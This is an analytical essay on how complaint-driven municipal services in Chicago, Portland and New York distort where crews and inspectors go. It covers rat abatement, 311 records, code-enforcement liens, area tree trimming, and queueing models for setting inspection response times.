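The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DSS's Rat Abatement Program* (July 2026) examined a service whose objective was almost entirely to respond to complaints. Between July 2023 and July 2024, Chicago's rodent control bureau handled complaints made through 311 mostly in the order they arrived. Its main goal was to send a crew with poison within five business days.

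The bureau reported how quickly it responded, but not whether there were fewer rats. Poison reduces an infestation for a while, but a female rat can have up to 84 offspring a year, so the population recovers if garbage and shelter remain. If rats return to an alley four times in a year and a crew arrives promptly each time, the bureau records four timely responses even though the alley still has rats. If the crew had removed the rats' food supply on the first visit, the bureau would have recorded only one timely response.

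Crews recorded some of the information the bureau needed to improve. On paper forms, they noted how many burrows they had baited, the condition of garbage carts, and weeds that could shelter rats. Managers told the auditors that nobody used these notes.

Complaints also missed large parts of the problem. Rats often live in sewers, where residents don't see them, and the city did not monitor sewers for rats. The bureau treated the yards of residential buildings only if they had fewer than five units, but about 43 percent of Chicago's homes are in larger buildings. Even eligible households needed someone at home between 7 and 9 on a weekday morning.

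The bureau treated some parks on a schedule without waiting for complaints. It chose downtown and lakefront parks that it considered highly visible, but few parks on the South and West Sides. Scheduled service can therefore be as uneven as complaint-based service if the city does not base the schedule on need.

In 2013 Chicago worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a model that used complaints about things such as overflowing garbage and tall weeds to forecast where rats would appear. The researchers planned a randomized trial to compare the forecasts with what crews found. One of them told the auditors that the city had mishandled the trial, and the project ended without establishing whether the model worked.

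The department agreed to survey more widely, set thresholds for action and measure trends in rat activity. It disputed the finding that it used poison before other methods, and said it had improved the program since the audit period. The draft reached the department 15 months after the auditors finished gathering evidence, so some of the findings may be out of date. Some of the promised changes depend on funding and better technology, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Can’t Keep Trying to Poison Its Way Out of Rat Problem* (2026).

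### A closed request may still be a real problem

A city that wants to learn from its complaints needs to know how each one was resolved. In its February 2026 audit of the 311 system, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that departments recorded the same outcome in different ways. When the software failed to merge duplicate reports, transportation crews canceled the extra ones or marked the problem as already addressed. Building inspectors and animal control staff closed them as "no cause", the label for complaints about problems that don't exist.

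Suppose five tenants report the same broken staircase and the software does not merge their reports. An inspector records one violation and closes the other four reports as "no cause". The city tells those four tenants that it found nothing wrong, and to an analyst, 80 percent of the building's complaints appear baseless. A model trained on these outcomes would give the building lower priority because more of its tenants had called.

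The waiting times that residents see are also unreliable. The website lists an "average completion time" over the last 12 months for each type of request, but for some types the number is the department's own target. For the 44 most common types, it reflects past performance but is the median, or middle value, rather than the average, so a few very long waits barely affect it. If five repairs take 2, 3, 4, 30 and 60 days, the median is 4 days and the average is almost 20.

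The displayed time may also cover only the first step of a job. The transportation and water departments set a target for each step, while the sanitation and buildings departments set one for the whole request, so comparing departments by how often they meet their targets would be misleading.

Some residents told the auditors that unclear outcomes had discouraged them from using the app. The auditors received just over 100 pieces of feedback, all from people who chose to respond, so the feedback does not show how common this reaction is. If it is common, poor record-keeping reduces future reports, and a department could mistake the drop for an improvement.

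The audit attributed the confusing records to software limits and a lack of shared definitions. It did not accuse departments of closing requests to improve their figures, nor did it compare neighborhoods. It also found that no city body was responsible for using 311 data to improve services across departments. The two employees who supported more than 40 departments could make suggestions but not enforce them.

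Managers agreed to explain the request process more clearly to residents and to work on a separate "duplicate" outcome, depending on funding and the software vendor. They also said the support unit had not existed for several years, but the auditors replied that they had interviewed people who described themselves as its members.

### In Portland, more complaints led to more fines

Residents of Portland, Oregon, objected to getting too much attention from the city, whereas the usual concern in Chicago is that neighborhoods that rarely complain get too little service. Portland has rules for private homes on matters such as tall grass, peeling paint and high fences, and it enforces them almost entirely in response to complaints. Since 2001, the city's ombudsman, who investigates grievances about local government, had received more complaints about this system than about any other program.

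A complaint brings an inspector, who also cites any other violations in view. The owner gets 15 or 30 days to correct them. If the violations remain, the city charges $299 a month for the first three months and $598 a month after that, and places a lien on the home, which is a claim on the proceeds if the owner sells. A loose gutter left unrepaired for a year after the deadline would cost the owner 3 × $299 + 9 × $598 = $6,279, before interest and other fees. The charges are the same for trivial and dangerous violations. One blind 79-year-old veteran owed more than $88,000 because of tall grass and the boat and vehicles on his property.

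The Portland Ombudsman's Office examined 15,227 complaints about owner-occupied homes from 2013 to 2018 in its 2021 study, *City's reliance on complaints for property maintenance enforcement*. It tested 59 neighborhood characteristics, such as income, crime and the age of homes, for an association with the rate of complaints. The two strongest positive associations were with the share of residents of color and the increase in home prices over five years. Neighborhoods where more people had advanced degrees had fewer complaints.

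About three of the 59 tests would appear significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level. Chance is unlikely to explain the two strongest associations, but they are hard to separate in this study because prices may have risen fastest in racially diverse neighborhoods.

It also lacked an independent count of violations, which is as much a problem for overgrown lawns as for potholes. Inspectors did not visit comparable streets where nobody had complained, so part of the difference in complaints could reflect a difference in the condition of homes.

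The researchers then followed the complaints through to violations and liens. The disparity between neighborhoods stayed the same, which suggests that inspectors did not treat neighborhoods differently once a complaint came in. But complaints determined where inspectors went, so inspecting fairly could not correct for uneven complaints. City officials could not have found the problem by checking whether inspectors treated each case fairly.

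More than 30 percent of all complaints were without merit, and inspectors found no violation in 46 percent of those about tall grass and weeds. Some owners may have mowed before the inspector came. Still, at 30 percent, the city would have made about 760 fruitless visits a year.

Who complained is less certain. Inspectors told the ombudsman's office that newcomers tended to complain about long-term residents. Zielinski (2025) reports in *Portland's property maintenance rules continue to disproportionately burden homeowners of color* that the complaints came mostly from areas where wealthy white residents were moving in and wanted to change how the neighborhood looked. This fits the association with rising home prices, but the 2021 analysis compared neighborhoods, not individual complainants, so long-term residents may also have complained about each other.

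### What Portland changed after 2021

City leaders accepted the study's recommendations. From 2022, the city gave low priority to housing cases with fewer than six noncritical violations in owner-occupied homes. It also waived fees for some low-income owners and allowed old liens to be reduced to zero in hardship cases. The new priorities did not apply to zoning violations or to nuisances such as trash and tall grass, which made up about half of the caseload.

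In January 2025, the Portland Ombudsman's Office reported in *Ombudsman's review finds City has partly implemented recommendations to reduce harm* that liens on owner-occupied homes still totaled nearly $11 million in June 2023, about the same as in 2021. The liens covered 290 homes, according to Zielinski, which works out to about $38,000 per home. Liens were larger and more numerous in areas with many low-value homes, and they tended to be larger where more Latino residents lived.

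The unchanged total is weak evidence about the effect of the 2022 policies, because liens build up over years and the total included many old cases. The city had not analyzed how the policies affected new cases, and its software could not easily identify owner-occupied homes.

The ombudsman's office wrote that under more equitable enforcement, liens would have no correlation with home values. That standard is too strict for judging complaint-based enforcement alone. Even if the city inspected homes at random, owners with less money would find it harder to pay for repairs and would end up with more liens. Removing that correlation would require changing the fines or paying for some of the repairs.

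The program's dependence on penalties also made reform harder. The bureau said about 60 percent of the program's funding came from the 10 percent of owners who did not correct violations in time. Fewer penalties would mean fewer inspectors unless the city replaced the income. Budget cuts had already eliminated a position for consulting the affected communities.

Portland acted faster, though only on its odor rule. In February 2024 a Vietnamese restaurant shut down after one person complained repeatedly about its smell and the city took enforcement action. That November the city council changed the rule so that the city investigates an odor only if at least five people living within 150 feet complain within 30 days. This prevents one determined neighbor from triggering an investigation, but it also means the city won't investigate a serious odor if fewer than five people live close enough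 to complain.

The rest of the system still depends on complaints. In 2026, the Portland Ombudsman's *2025 Ombudsman Annual Report* noted that the city had accepted the 2021 recommendations but not fully carried them out. Hispanic or Latino people were also underrepresented among those who complained to the ombudsman in 2025, making up 5 percent of complainants who gave their race or ethnicity, compared with 12 percent of the city's population.

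### Repairs reward reports, and penalties punish the people reported

Frequent complaints can help a neighborhood when they lead to repairs but hurt it when they lead to penalties. Suppose East and West each have 100 homes with equally serious code violations, and neighbors complain about 60 of them in East and 20 in West. Inspectors confirm every violation, and one cited owner in ten can't afford to fix it and ends up with a lien. That leaves six liens in East and two in West. If the complaints had been about potholes and the city had repaired every one reported, East would have gained 60 repairs and West 20.

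All taxpayers share the cost when the city fills a pothole, and the person who reported it usually benefits. But when the city fines a homeowner, that homeowner pays the whole fine, while the neighbor who complained may gain a tidier street. East's extra complaints therefore hurt the owners who are fined rather than everyone there, and those owners may have quite different incomes and backgrounds from the people who complain.

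Complaint counts by neighborhood don't show this conflict. If newcomers to a diverse neighborhood complain about their neighbors' yards, its reporting rate rises, and a city might conclude that residents there have a lot of influence at city hall. But for the owners with liens, a higher rate means more exposure to other people's complaints.

Some complaints help one person and penalize another. A tenant who reports a cold apartment may get the heat back while the landlord pays a fine, so fewer complaints would protect landlords and hurt tenants. A city should therefore look at who benefits from each type of request and who is penalized before deciding whether a neighborhood's high complaint count is a sign of advantage.

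This also affects how a city should correct for uneven reporting. With potholes, dividing complaints by reporting propensity sends more crews to West, where residents would probably welcome them. With code violations, the same correction sends more inspectors to West to look for the 80 homes that nobody reported. If they found all of them, West would have ten liens instead of two. The city would have treated the two districts more equally by penalizing more people. Portland's decision to give low priority to minor housing violations suggests that a city could instead stop penalizing problems it would not have looked for without a complaint.

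## What happened when Chicago stopped trimming trees by request?

Chicago went further than Portland in 2023, when it stopped taking routine requests to trim street trees. Crews now work through the city area by area.

When Chicago stopped trimming trees by request, it returned to an older practice. Until 1999, the city's Department of Streets and Sanitation trimmed every tree in one section of the city before moving to the next, and covered the whole city every five years, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning Inefficient Tree Trimming Operations at the Bureau of Forestry* (2019). After 311 arrived in 1999, the department trimmed trees in the order that residents asked. Crews drove across the city from one request to the next, and many trees that nobody called about went more than ten years without a trim.

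### A forecast, an objection and a switch

In 2009 the department's forestry bureau hired a consulting firm, Monitor Group, to study the problem. The consultants found that about 206,000 trees, or 40 percent of those along the city's streets, had not been trimmed for at least ten years. They forecast that with area trimming each crew would trim 147 percent more trees a day and the cost per tree would fall by 60 percent. The saving follows from the higher output if a crew's daily cost stays the same, since 1/2.47 is about 40 percent.

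The consultants also expected crews to spend 35 percent less time traveling. Less travel alone could produce the forecast gain only if crews had been driving for about four-fifths of the day. Much of the gain therefore had to come from other changes, such as setting up the equipment once for a whole row of trees.

The city kept taking requests. When the inspector general urged the department to reconsider ten years later, Commissioner Tully (2019) replied that it would need at least 15 to 20 more crews to trim every tree every seven to ten years. The department had a budget for only 11 trimming crews in 2021, according to The Daily Line's *Beefed up forestry crews will help shift city*.

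A shortage of crews matters for safety, but it doesn't by itself justify sending them back and forth across the city. At 40,000 trees a year, a round of 550,000 trees would take almost 14 years, and a dangerous branch could fall long before crews reached it. Tully's objection was therefore reasonable if area trimming saved little time. If Monitor Group was right, the existing crews could have finished a round in less than six years.

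Tully's successor, Cole Stallard, also wanted more crews, but he supported the change. "Chasing 311s on trimming does not work," he told the city council in October 2022, and he predicted up to 30 percent more trims. The council paid for more workers. In early 2023 the department stopped taking requests except in emergencies and spent several months on its backlog. That April it sent crews to the first of 800 half-mile squares, which the city calls grids.

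### How much of the gain came from the new method?

The city's total number of trims rose by 118 percent in the first 18 months, according to the Illinois Answers Project, an investigative newsroom that reviewed the city's data. The consultants at Monitor Group had forecast a 147 percent rise in trims per crew per day, and the department had also roughly doubled the number of trimming crews. With twice the crews, the forecast implied 2 × 2.47 = 4.94 times as many trims, a rise of 394 percent.

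If twice as many crews trimmed 2.18 times as many trees, each crew trimmed only 9 percent more. The extra crews would then account for 100 of the 118 percentage points of increase, and the new method for the other 18, or about 15 percent of the gain.

The calculation depends on how many trees the city used to trim, which is uncertain. The department closed about 20,000 requests a year from 2019 to 2022. A spokesperson estimated that this meant 40,000 trees, because crews often trimmed several trees per request. But Joe McCarthy of the forestry bureau put the old total at about 25,000 trees a year, according to the Chicago Urban Forestry Advisory Board's *Minutes* (2024).

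The yearly average also depends on the end date. The city reported nearly 124,000 trims by September 2024 but only 130,000 by early December. Storms may have interrupted the work that autumn, or the two figures may not cover the same trims. Over the 20 months to December, the average was about 78,000 trees a year, compared with about 87,000 in the newsroom's calculation.

| Trees a year before | Trees a year after | Rise in total | Change per crew, if crews doubled |
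|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 87,000 | 118% | +9% |
| 40,000 | 78,000 | 95% | −2% |
| 25,000 | 87,000 | 249% | +74% |
| 25,000 | 78,000 | 212% | +56% |

The new method could therefore account for anywhere from none to about 60 percent of the gain. None of the four estimates is close to the forecast.

Even the gain per crew may not come from working area by area, because the trimming season also became longer. In 2019 the bureau trimmed trees only from about June through December and removed trees the rest of the year. In January 2025 crews trimmed 9,672 trees, according to the Chicago Urban Forestry Advisory Board's *Feb 2025 Minutes* (2025). That is more than the 9,342 they had trimmed by the end of July in 2022.

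The longer season inflates some of the city's comparisons. The City of Chicago's *Area Trimming* reports a 352 percent improvement between April–June 2022 and the same months of 2023. If the 2022 season began in June, as it did in 2019, April and May 2022 fell outside it. Hegarty (2023), in *More than triple the number of trees trimmed this year*, reported a similar comparison of 34,262 trims by July 31, 2023, with 9,342 a year earlier.

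The work on each tree may have changed as well. Malcolm Whiteside, who then ran the forestry bureau, told Hegarty's meeting of the advisory board that crews were mostly doing maintenance trimming and generally not removing major limbs. Trees that residents had complained about probably needed more work. But many trees on the first round had gone ten years without a trim, so the second round should go faster.

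The results look more favorable when measured against staffing than against the number of crews. The council funded 160 workers for trimming and removal in 2022, 191 in 2023 and 210 in 2024, so staffing over the first 18 months averaged about 25 percent above its 2022 level. If the spokesperson's estimate of the old total is right, trims per funded worker rose by about 74 percent. But the bureau may have achieved part of that increase by moving workers from removing trees to trimming them, which it could also have done while taking requests.

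Daily crew records could settle much of this. Crews were still working through old requests in the first months of 2023 and were working by area in the same months of 2024, so comparing trees trimmed per crew per day across the two periods would hold the season constant. The records would also need to include each tree's size and the work done on it, since a crew can trim five saplings in the time it takes to trim one old maple.

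### Who gained from the change?

City officials presented area trimming as fairer as well as faster, since North Side residents had been more likely to request trims. Illinois Answers similarly found many majority-white wards on the North and Northwest Sides among those with the most requests. (A ward is a city council district.)

The inspector general's figures from 2019 seem to contradict this. From 2011 to 2018 the department completed 10,431 requests in the 34th Ward, then a mostly Black ward on the Far South Side, compared with 7,350 in the 46th, 48th and 49th Wards combined, all on the north lakefront. Completed requests took an average of 151 days in the 46th Ward and 139 in the 43rd, which includes much of affluent Lincoln Park, but 63.5 in the 23rd Ward on the Southwest Side.

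Both accounts could be true. The North Side has many more wards than the few that the inspector general singled out, and requests filed are not the same as requests completed. The totals also aren't adjusted for the number of trees in each ward. The lakefront wards are compact and full of apartment buildings, while the old 34th Ward had more detached houses and probably more street trees. If the 34th had 18,000 trees and the three lakefront wards had 12,000 combined, the department would have completed slightly more requests per tree in the lakefront wards (0.61) than in the 34th (0.58).

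Those tree counts are invented because, as Tully acknowledged, the city had no complete inventory of its trees. Without one, the ward totals cannot show whether the old system favored white neighborhoods. They also leave out differences within a ward or district, which may be large. Linda Hodge had lived on her block in West Pullman, on the Far South Side, for 14 years before she saw a crew trim a tree there.

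The differences in waiting times are odd for a department that said it took requests in order. Politics may partly explain them. Felix Cardona, who represents the 31st Ward, told Illinois Answers that an alderperson with "a relationship within the department" would not have to wait 18 months for a trim. The averages leave out requests that were still open, as does the buildings department's performance report.

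By September 2024 crews had trimmed more than 4,200 trees in the 28th Ward, on the West Side, but fewer than 1,500 in Cardona's ward on the Northwest Side. The 28th Ward may have had an early turn, so the difference doesn't yet show that the West Side will get more service in the long run. Managers had no formula for choosing where to begin, and they started with some areas that had sent the most complaints and some where people "just never called", in Stallard's words.

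Ward numbers are also a poor basis for comparing the two systems, because a new map that took effect in 2023 moved the 34th Ward from the Far South Side to the downtown area. A fair test would use the same neighborhood boundaries for both systems and measure the share of each neighborhood's trees that crews trimmed under each.

The new schedule could create a different imbalance, because giving each ward equal time would mean longer waits in wards with more trees. The City of Chicago's *Tree Trimming* gives the goal of working in every ward every week. According to the 40th Ward's *Area Tree Trimming Begins April 18th!* (2023), one or two crews would come to that ward on Tuesdays. If crews trimmed 1,750 trees a year in every ward, a complete round would take about three and a half years in a ward with 6,000 trees and more than ten years in one with 18,000.

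### Refused requests and incomplete trims

Residents can still report tree emergencies to 311. The department has not defined "emergency," but Stallard said it typically meant trees that had fallen across streets or were leaning on utility wires. Edward Bury, who lives in Avondale, spent months asking for a trim because he feared a branch over his yard would fall on him. His alderperson's office told him he would have to wait and could not say how long.

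If a round takes seven years and grids come up in no particular order, a resident who notices a bad branch will wait three and a half years on average. That is much longer than the ward averages from 2016 to 2018, although some people waited up to three years under the old system. Alderperson Andre Vasquez once requested a trim and saw an estimated wait of two weeks, which was still the estimate a year later.

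Area trimming thus helps trees that nobody would have reported, but it is worse for some people who would have called. This is a sensible trade for routine pruning but risky for dead limbs over yards and sidewalks. An inspector could tell the two apart, so members of the advisory board proposed a "tree inspection" option in 311, separate from the grid schedule. Whiteside cautioned that inspectors looked for hazards and trees to remove, not trees that only needed pruning, and that "we're not looking for extra work". The proposal was still on the board's agenda in June 2025.

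Without such an option, residents have a reason to report routine problems as emergencies. An alderperson's representative on the board said people might be misusing the "Tree Emergency" category. If this happens often enough, the emergency queue will work like the old request system.

Alderpersons lost influence too. Under the old system they could press the bureau to help a constituent. In August 2024 ward offices still emailed Whiteside 12 times to ask for immediate trims. Scott Waguespack of the 32nd Ward said his staff took several calls a week about tree emergencies and had to decide which to forward. Byron Sigcho-Lopez of the 25th wanted alderpersons to be able to speed up urgent cases if they gave reasons under agreed criteria. This would be easier to defend than relying on personal relationships, because residents whose alderperson had fewer connections could meet the same criteria.

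Alderpersons kept their influence over tree removals. Under a custom from Mayor Richard M. Daley's time, each could have 20 trees a year removed at their discretion. In October 2024, the advisory board asked the mayor to end the practice, but it had received no answer by February 2025.

Some residents complained about the quality of the work. A former city environment commissioner said a crew on her block had cut only the low branches and left the tops of some trees untouched. Hodge's tree still had dead branches after the crew left, and the workers told her to call her alderperson, as residents had done under the old system. Board members, by contrast, worried that crews were stripping too many branches. According to the Chicago Urban Forestry Advisory Board (2024), Whiteside had told crews to "calm down on this".

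It is unclear whether area trimming caused these problems, because nobody published a comparable record of poor trims from before 2023. Crews did lack a written standard. McCarthy told the board that the only guidelines were a draft about ten years old, which the bureau had not given to crews. He also said that police sometimes asked for higher pruning to improve visibility in high-crime areas, and that crews then pruned that way elsewhere. Supervision was thin too, because one official was both deputy commissioner and general superintendent.

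### Counting grids or counting trees

Once the city stopped counting requests, it needed another measure of progress. By September 2024 crews had finished 119 of 800 grids, or 15 percent. At that pace, a full round would take nearly ten years. Stallard preferred to measure progress by the number of trees trimmed. By then crews had trimmed nearly 124,000 of about 580,000, or 21 percent, a pace that would complete the round by 2030.

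The grid count ignores work in unfinished grids. An average grid has 580,000/800 = 725 trees, so 119 average grids would contain only about 86,000. The other 38,000 trims must have been in unfinished grids or in finished ones with more trees than average. Grids also differ in how much work they take, so a department could raise its count by starting with those that have few trees.

The tree count has other weaknesses. Officials have given totals ranging from 550,000 to nearly 600,000. A tree that an inspector finds healthy may need no trim and so go uncounted, and a tree that a crew visits twice may be counted twice. A hurried trim of the low branches counts as much as a careful one. If managers judged crews by this number, crews would score best by moving quickly through streets with many easy trees and leaving the difficult ones for later.

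Crews finished 54 grids and trimmed 39,442 trees in roughly the first five months of 2025, according to the Chicago Urban Forestry Advisory Board's *June 2025 Agenda* (2025).

| | April 2023 to December 2024 | January to early June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grids finished | 121 | 54 |
| Trees trimmed | about 130,000 | 39,442 |
| Trees trimmed per finished grid | about 1,070 | 730 |
| Grids finished per month | about 6 | about 11 |
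| Trees trimmed per month | about 6,500 | about 7,900 |

The work had sped up by about 80 percent measured in grids finished and about 20 percent measured in trees trimmed, probably because crews were completing grids they had started in 2024. By June 2025 they had finished 175 of the 800 grids, or 22 percent, and trimmed about 169,000 trees, or 29 percent. At the pace of early 2025, the first round would end around 2030 by either measure.

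In *City Of Chicago Celebrates Arbor Day with Tree-Planting Event* (2025), from the Chicago Mayor's Press Office, Stallard said crews had trimmed more than 180,000 trees in two years. The advisory board's figures from the same month add up to only about 156,000, plus any trims in the last weeks of December 2024. The larger number may include requests that crews cleared in early 2023, before area trimming began.

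Neither count measures whether streets are safer. Whiteside said in August 2023 that tree emergencies had fallen. Crews had trimmed only about 6 percent of the city's trees by then, so calmer weather is a more likely reason. Storms later caused about 5,000 tree emergencies, according to notes from the Chicago Tree Equity Working Group (2025). A better test would compare emergencies in finished and unfinished grids after the same storm, adjusting for the number and age of the trees.

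That comparison requires the inventory that Tully had said the bureau would work on in 2020. By late 2024 the city had a $3 million grant for it, but in July 2025 it had yet to invite bids from contractors. McCarthy thought the inventory could also create a problem, because the city might be liable if a tree fell that it knew was dead or dying but could not afford to deal with. He also expected the inventory to turn up several thousand high-risk trees, which would temporarily slow grid trimming.

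In early 2025, the bureau was also still short of its goal of 30 crews a day. It sent out about 25, including those that removed trees. The program continued in 2026, when Tunney (2026), in *City's tree-trimming program branches out in right direction*, praised crews for working through mild winter days. Tunney, a former alderperson who had called for the change in 2021, credited increased funding as well as area trimming.

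## What can a city use in place of raw counts, and at what cost?

Chicago replaced tree trimming requests with a schedule, but a city can also keep taking reports and change how it uses them. Liu and colleagues suggested that New York's parks department could rank problems by when they probably occurred instead of when someone reported them, or give more crews to areas where people report slowly. To learn about problems that nobody has reported, the department would have to inspect those areas on its own initiative or persuade more residents to report.

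### Adjusting for late reports

Suppose someone in Manhattan reports a dangerous limb on Monday morning, and someone in Queens reports a similar one on Tuesday morning. A queue sorted by report date puts the Manhattan limb first. But the estimated average reporting delay is 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens, so the Manhattan limb probably broke on Saturday and the Queens limb on Friday. A queue sorted by estimated break date would put the Queens limb first.

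For hazards like these, the adjustment can move a report ahead of another only if the other was filed no more than about two days earlier. For root, sewer and sidewalk problems, where the estimated delays are 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens, a new report from Queens would go ahead of every Manhattan report from the previous 110 days. The adjustment therefore changes the queue most for the least urgent problems. It also depends heavily on the choice of model, since the gap between the two boroughs almost disappears in one version.

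A slow report can also mean fewer people are in danger. People take longer to report a limb over a quiet road partly because fewer of them walk under it. Liu and colleagues propose the adjustment only for incidents of the same type, but two hazards of the same type can still differ a lot in how many people pass below them.

Extra crews would instead shorten the wait after a report, to make up for the delay in reporting. This has a limit, because crews can't respond to a problem before they know about it. In Manhattan, the median waits for an inspection and for a repair are each less than a day for the most dangerous tree problems. On average, the city has already dealt with such a problem there before residents of any other borough would have reported a similar one.

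### Eighty repairs and twenty known potholes

In the example of East and West, residents report 60 of East's 100 potholes and 20 of West's 100. If the city can make 80 repairs, dividing reports by reporting propensity gives an estimate of 100 potholes in each district, so each is assigned 40 repairs. But the city knows of only 20 potholes in West. It can leave West's other 20 repairs unused or send those crews back to East, which would restore the 60–20 split it was trying to correct.

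To do better, someone has to look for potholes in West. Suppose the district has 1,000 blocks, its 80 unreported potholes are scattered at random, and inspecting 25 blocks costs as much as one repair. Inspectors would find one pothole per 12.5 blocks on average, so the money for one repair would pay for finding two potholes. If the city gives up eight repairs, inspectors can check 200 blocks and find about 16 potholes, and the city can make 36 repairs in each district.

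| | Repairs in East | Repairs in West | Repairs given up for searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow reports | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Divide by propensity, without searching | 40 | 20 | 0 (20 repairs unused) |
| Divide by propensity and search West | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| Persuade West's residents to report 40 potholes | 40 | 40 | 0 (plus the cost of persuasion) |

Giving each district the same number of repairs therefore reduces the city's total by a tenth. If inspections were five times as expensive, the city would lose about 22 repairs, and each district would get about 29. This is why cheap ways of searching, such as cameras on street sweepers, matter even if they miss some potholes.

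Persuading people to report looks cheapest in the table, but West's reports would have to double. Evidence from Buffalo, New York, suggests a smaller effect. The city runs Clean Sweeps, which bring services to a place without waiting for complaints. *When Residents Report* (2025), from the Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative, reports that residents who benefited from a sweep were more likely to use 911 and 311 than those who did not. According to Vital City's *Revealing Hidden Signals in City Hotline Data*, in the six months after a sweep they were 42 percent more likely to call 911 about drug crime than residents near similar properties, and 9 percent more likely to make 311 requests about problems such as trash or graffiti.

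If West's reports rose by 9 percent, the city would learn of about 22 potholes instead of 20. But the Buffalo residents called more after the city came to them unasked, so inspections in West might both find potholes directly and increase reporting.

### What New York's parks department adopted

The department was considering all these remedies when Liu and colleagues published their study. It does not appear to have adopted the adjustment for late reports. Liu and Garg describe a dashboard that sorts requests by category and then by age, and mention no correction for the time before the first report.

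The department inspects trees for danger both in response to requests and on routine rounds, and it ranks the necessary work by a single risk assessment, according to NYC Parks' *Managing Tree Risk*. Inspectors consider how likely a tree or limb is to fall, how likely it is to hit someone or something, and how much harm it would do. The department aims to deal with extreme risks within 7 days and high risks within 28. Both periods start at the inspection, so a tree that nobody has inspected still has no deadline.

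The department made its largest change in tree planting, where it stopped taking requests. It had a backlog of more than 42,000 requests, and residents waited two to seven years (NYC Parks, 2024). It divided the city into more than 400 zones and now aims to plant 18,000 trees a year, filling every available site in each zone once every nine years. Neighborhoods that score high on the city's Heat Vulnerability Index come first. NYC Parks' *Neighborhood Tree Planting Program* schedules the first full cycle for 2027 to 2035. The team that ran the reporting study developed a program to help choose the order of blocks, balancing need against an even spread across the city.

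At 18,000 trees a year, the department would plant 162,000 trees over the cycle, almost four times the backlog. It could have cleared the backlog in under two and a half years if every requested site was suitable. People who had asked would have had their trees sooner, but about three-quarters of the sites would have stayed empty until someone asked.

The new schedule does not clearly make the average requester wait longer. If a resident's zone is equally likely to come up at any point in the cycle, the expected wait is four and a half years, which is also the midpoint of the old range. Residents who asked for a tree and live in one of the last zones lose the most.

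Scheduled work can also fall behind. The department prunes street trees neighborhood by neighborhood, according to NYC Parks' *Tree Services*. The NYC Comptroller's *New York City's Living Infrastructure* (2026) reports that it pruned about 54,000 in fiscal year 2024, short of its target of 65,000. If all 700,000 street trees need pruning, a full round would take 13 years at that pace, compared with 11 at the target pace. The report notes that storms diverted the department from routine maintenance, and that 274 positions in forestry, horticulture and park enforcement depended on one-year funding.

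### A model for setting response times

Unless the budget grows, extra crews for one borough have to come from somewhere else. Liu and Garg modeled the downsides of such a shift and used the model to redesign the department's service level agreements for inspections.

Each type of request in each borough has its own queue. Let C be the number of inspections a borough can do per day, φ the share of them that it guarantees to one type of request, and s the number of those requests per day that it intends to inspect. If requests arrive at random and inspection times vary randomly around a fixed average, the chance that a request waits longer than z days satisfies

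Pr(T > z) ≤ e^(−(φC − s)z)

The expression φC − s is the spare capacity for that type of request. To keep the share of late inspections at or below α, the borough can promise a response time of

z = ln(1/α) / (φC − s)

Suppose a borough intends to inspect 8 hazards a day and guarantees capacity for 10. It can promise to inspect 90 percent of them within ln(10)/2, or about 1.2, days. If it guarantees capacity for only 8.5, the promised time rises to 4.6 days. The 15 percent cut in capacity quadruples the promised time because 8 of the 10 daily inspections were already needed to keep up with new requests.

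In this model, the city divides its inspectors among the boroughs, which sets each C, and schedules their work by choosing the shares φ. When one queue is empty, its inspectors help with the others. Each pair of decisions produces a set of response times, so the city can search for the pair that best serves its goals and publish the resulting times as its promises.

Liu and Garg measure those goals with the cost of a request:

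cost = w × [π × z + (1 − π) × D]

The weight w reflects how urgent that type of problem is, π is the share of requests that inspectors get to, and D is the penalty for never inspecting one, which the main analysis sets at 100 days. The efficiency loss is the total cost of all requests. The equity loss is the difference in cost per request between the worst-served and best-served boroughs, added up across request types.

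The two objectives can conflict even when nobody wants to favor a borough. Suppose a busy borough receives nine equally urgent requests a day and a quiet one receives one. The city inspects every request and can do 10.2 inspections a day, so it has spare capacity of 0.2 a day to divide between the boroughs. The table shows the deadlines the city could promise to meet for half of the requests.

| | Busy borough | Quiet borough | Promised days, added over a day's requests |
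|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient division | 4.6 days | 13.9 days | 55 |
| Equal promises | 6.9 days | 6.9 days | 69 |
| One queue for the whole city | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 35 |

The most efficient division gives the busy borough three times as much spare capacity, because each borough's share is proportional to the square root of the product of its requests and their weight. Extra capacity in the busy borough shortens the wait for nine requests, compared with one in the other borough. Promising both boroughs the same wait raises the total by 25 percent, which Liu and Garg call the price of equity. With 10.4 inspections a day, the spare capacity would double and every time in the table would halve. Equal promises would still raise the total by 25 percent, but the increase would be 7 days instead of 14.

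A single queue does best in this example because inspectors never sit idle in one borough while requests wait in the other. But the calculation leaves out travel between boroughs.

### How much efficiency did equity cost in New York?

The formula assumes a steady flow of requests and enough inspectors to handle every request the city accepts. In New York, requests vary with seasons and storms, and many never get an inspection. Liu and Garg therefore simulated the department's work day by day, using 75,076 requests from 2019 and the department's actual daily number of inspections. Each policy set budgets, scheduling and how readily each borough dropped each type of request. They searched thousands of policies and found the most efficient one, the most equitable one and one that balanced the two goals.

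The researchers then tested the same policies on requests from 2021 and 2022. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the loss from the department's actual inspections, so lower is better.

| | Efficiency loss, 2019 | Equity loss, 2019 | Efficiency loss, 2021 | Equity loss, 2021 | Efficiency loss, 2022 | Equity loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient policy | 80 | 83 | 76 | 66 | 66 | 62 |
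| Most equitable policy | 90 | 43 | 69 | 46 | 72 | 53 |
| Balanced policy | 81 | 45 | 74 | 52 | 67 | 50 |

In 2019 the most equitable policy had a 48 percent lower equity loss than the most efficient one, and an efficiency loss about 13 percent higher. The balanced policy achieved nearly the same gain in equity with an efficiency loss only about 1 percent higher. On the 2021 requests, the policy chosen for equity was also the most efficient of the three. All three did better than the department's actual inspections on both measures, so fairness between boroughs need not require a large loss of efficiency when the existing arrangement is far from the best available. Letting inspectors work across the whole city improved efficiency by a further 5 percent, much less than in the two-borough example, partly because the simulation kept a separate queue for each borough.

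But the equity score does not capture a large new inequality. The next table shows the share of requests that inspectors reached in 2019 and the share they would have reached under the balanced policy.

| | Manhattan, actual | Manhattan, balanced policy | Queens, actual | Queens, balanced policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 73% | 97% | 84% | 99% |
| Illegal tree damage | 50% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
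| Pruning | 86% | 28% | 24% | 7% |
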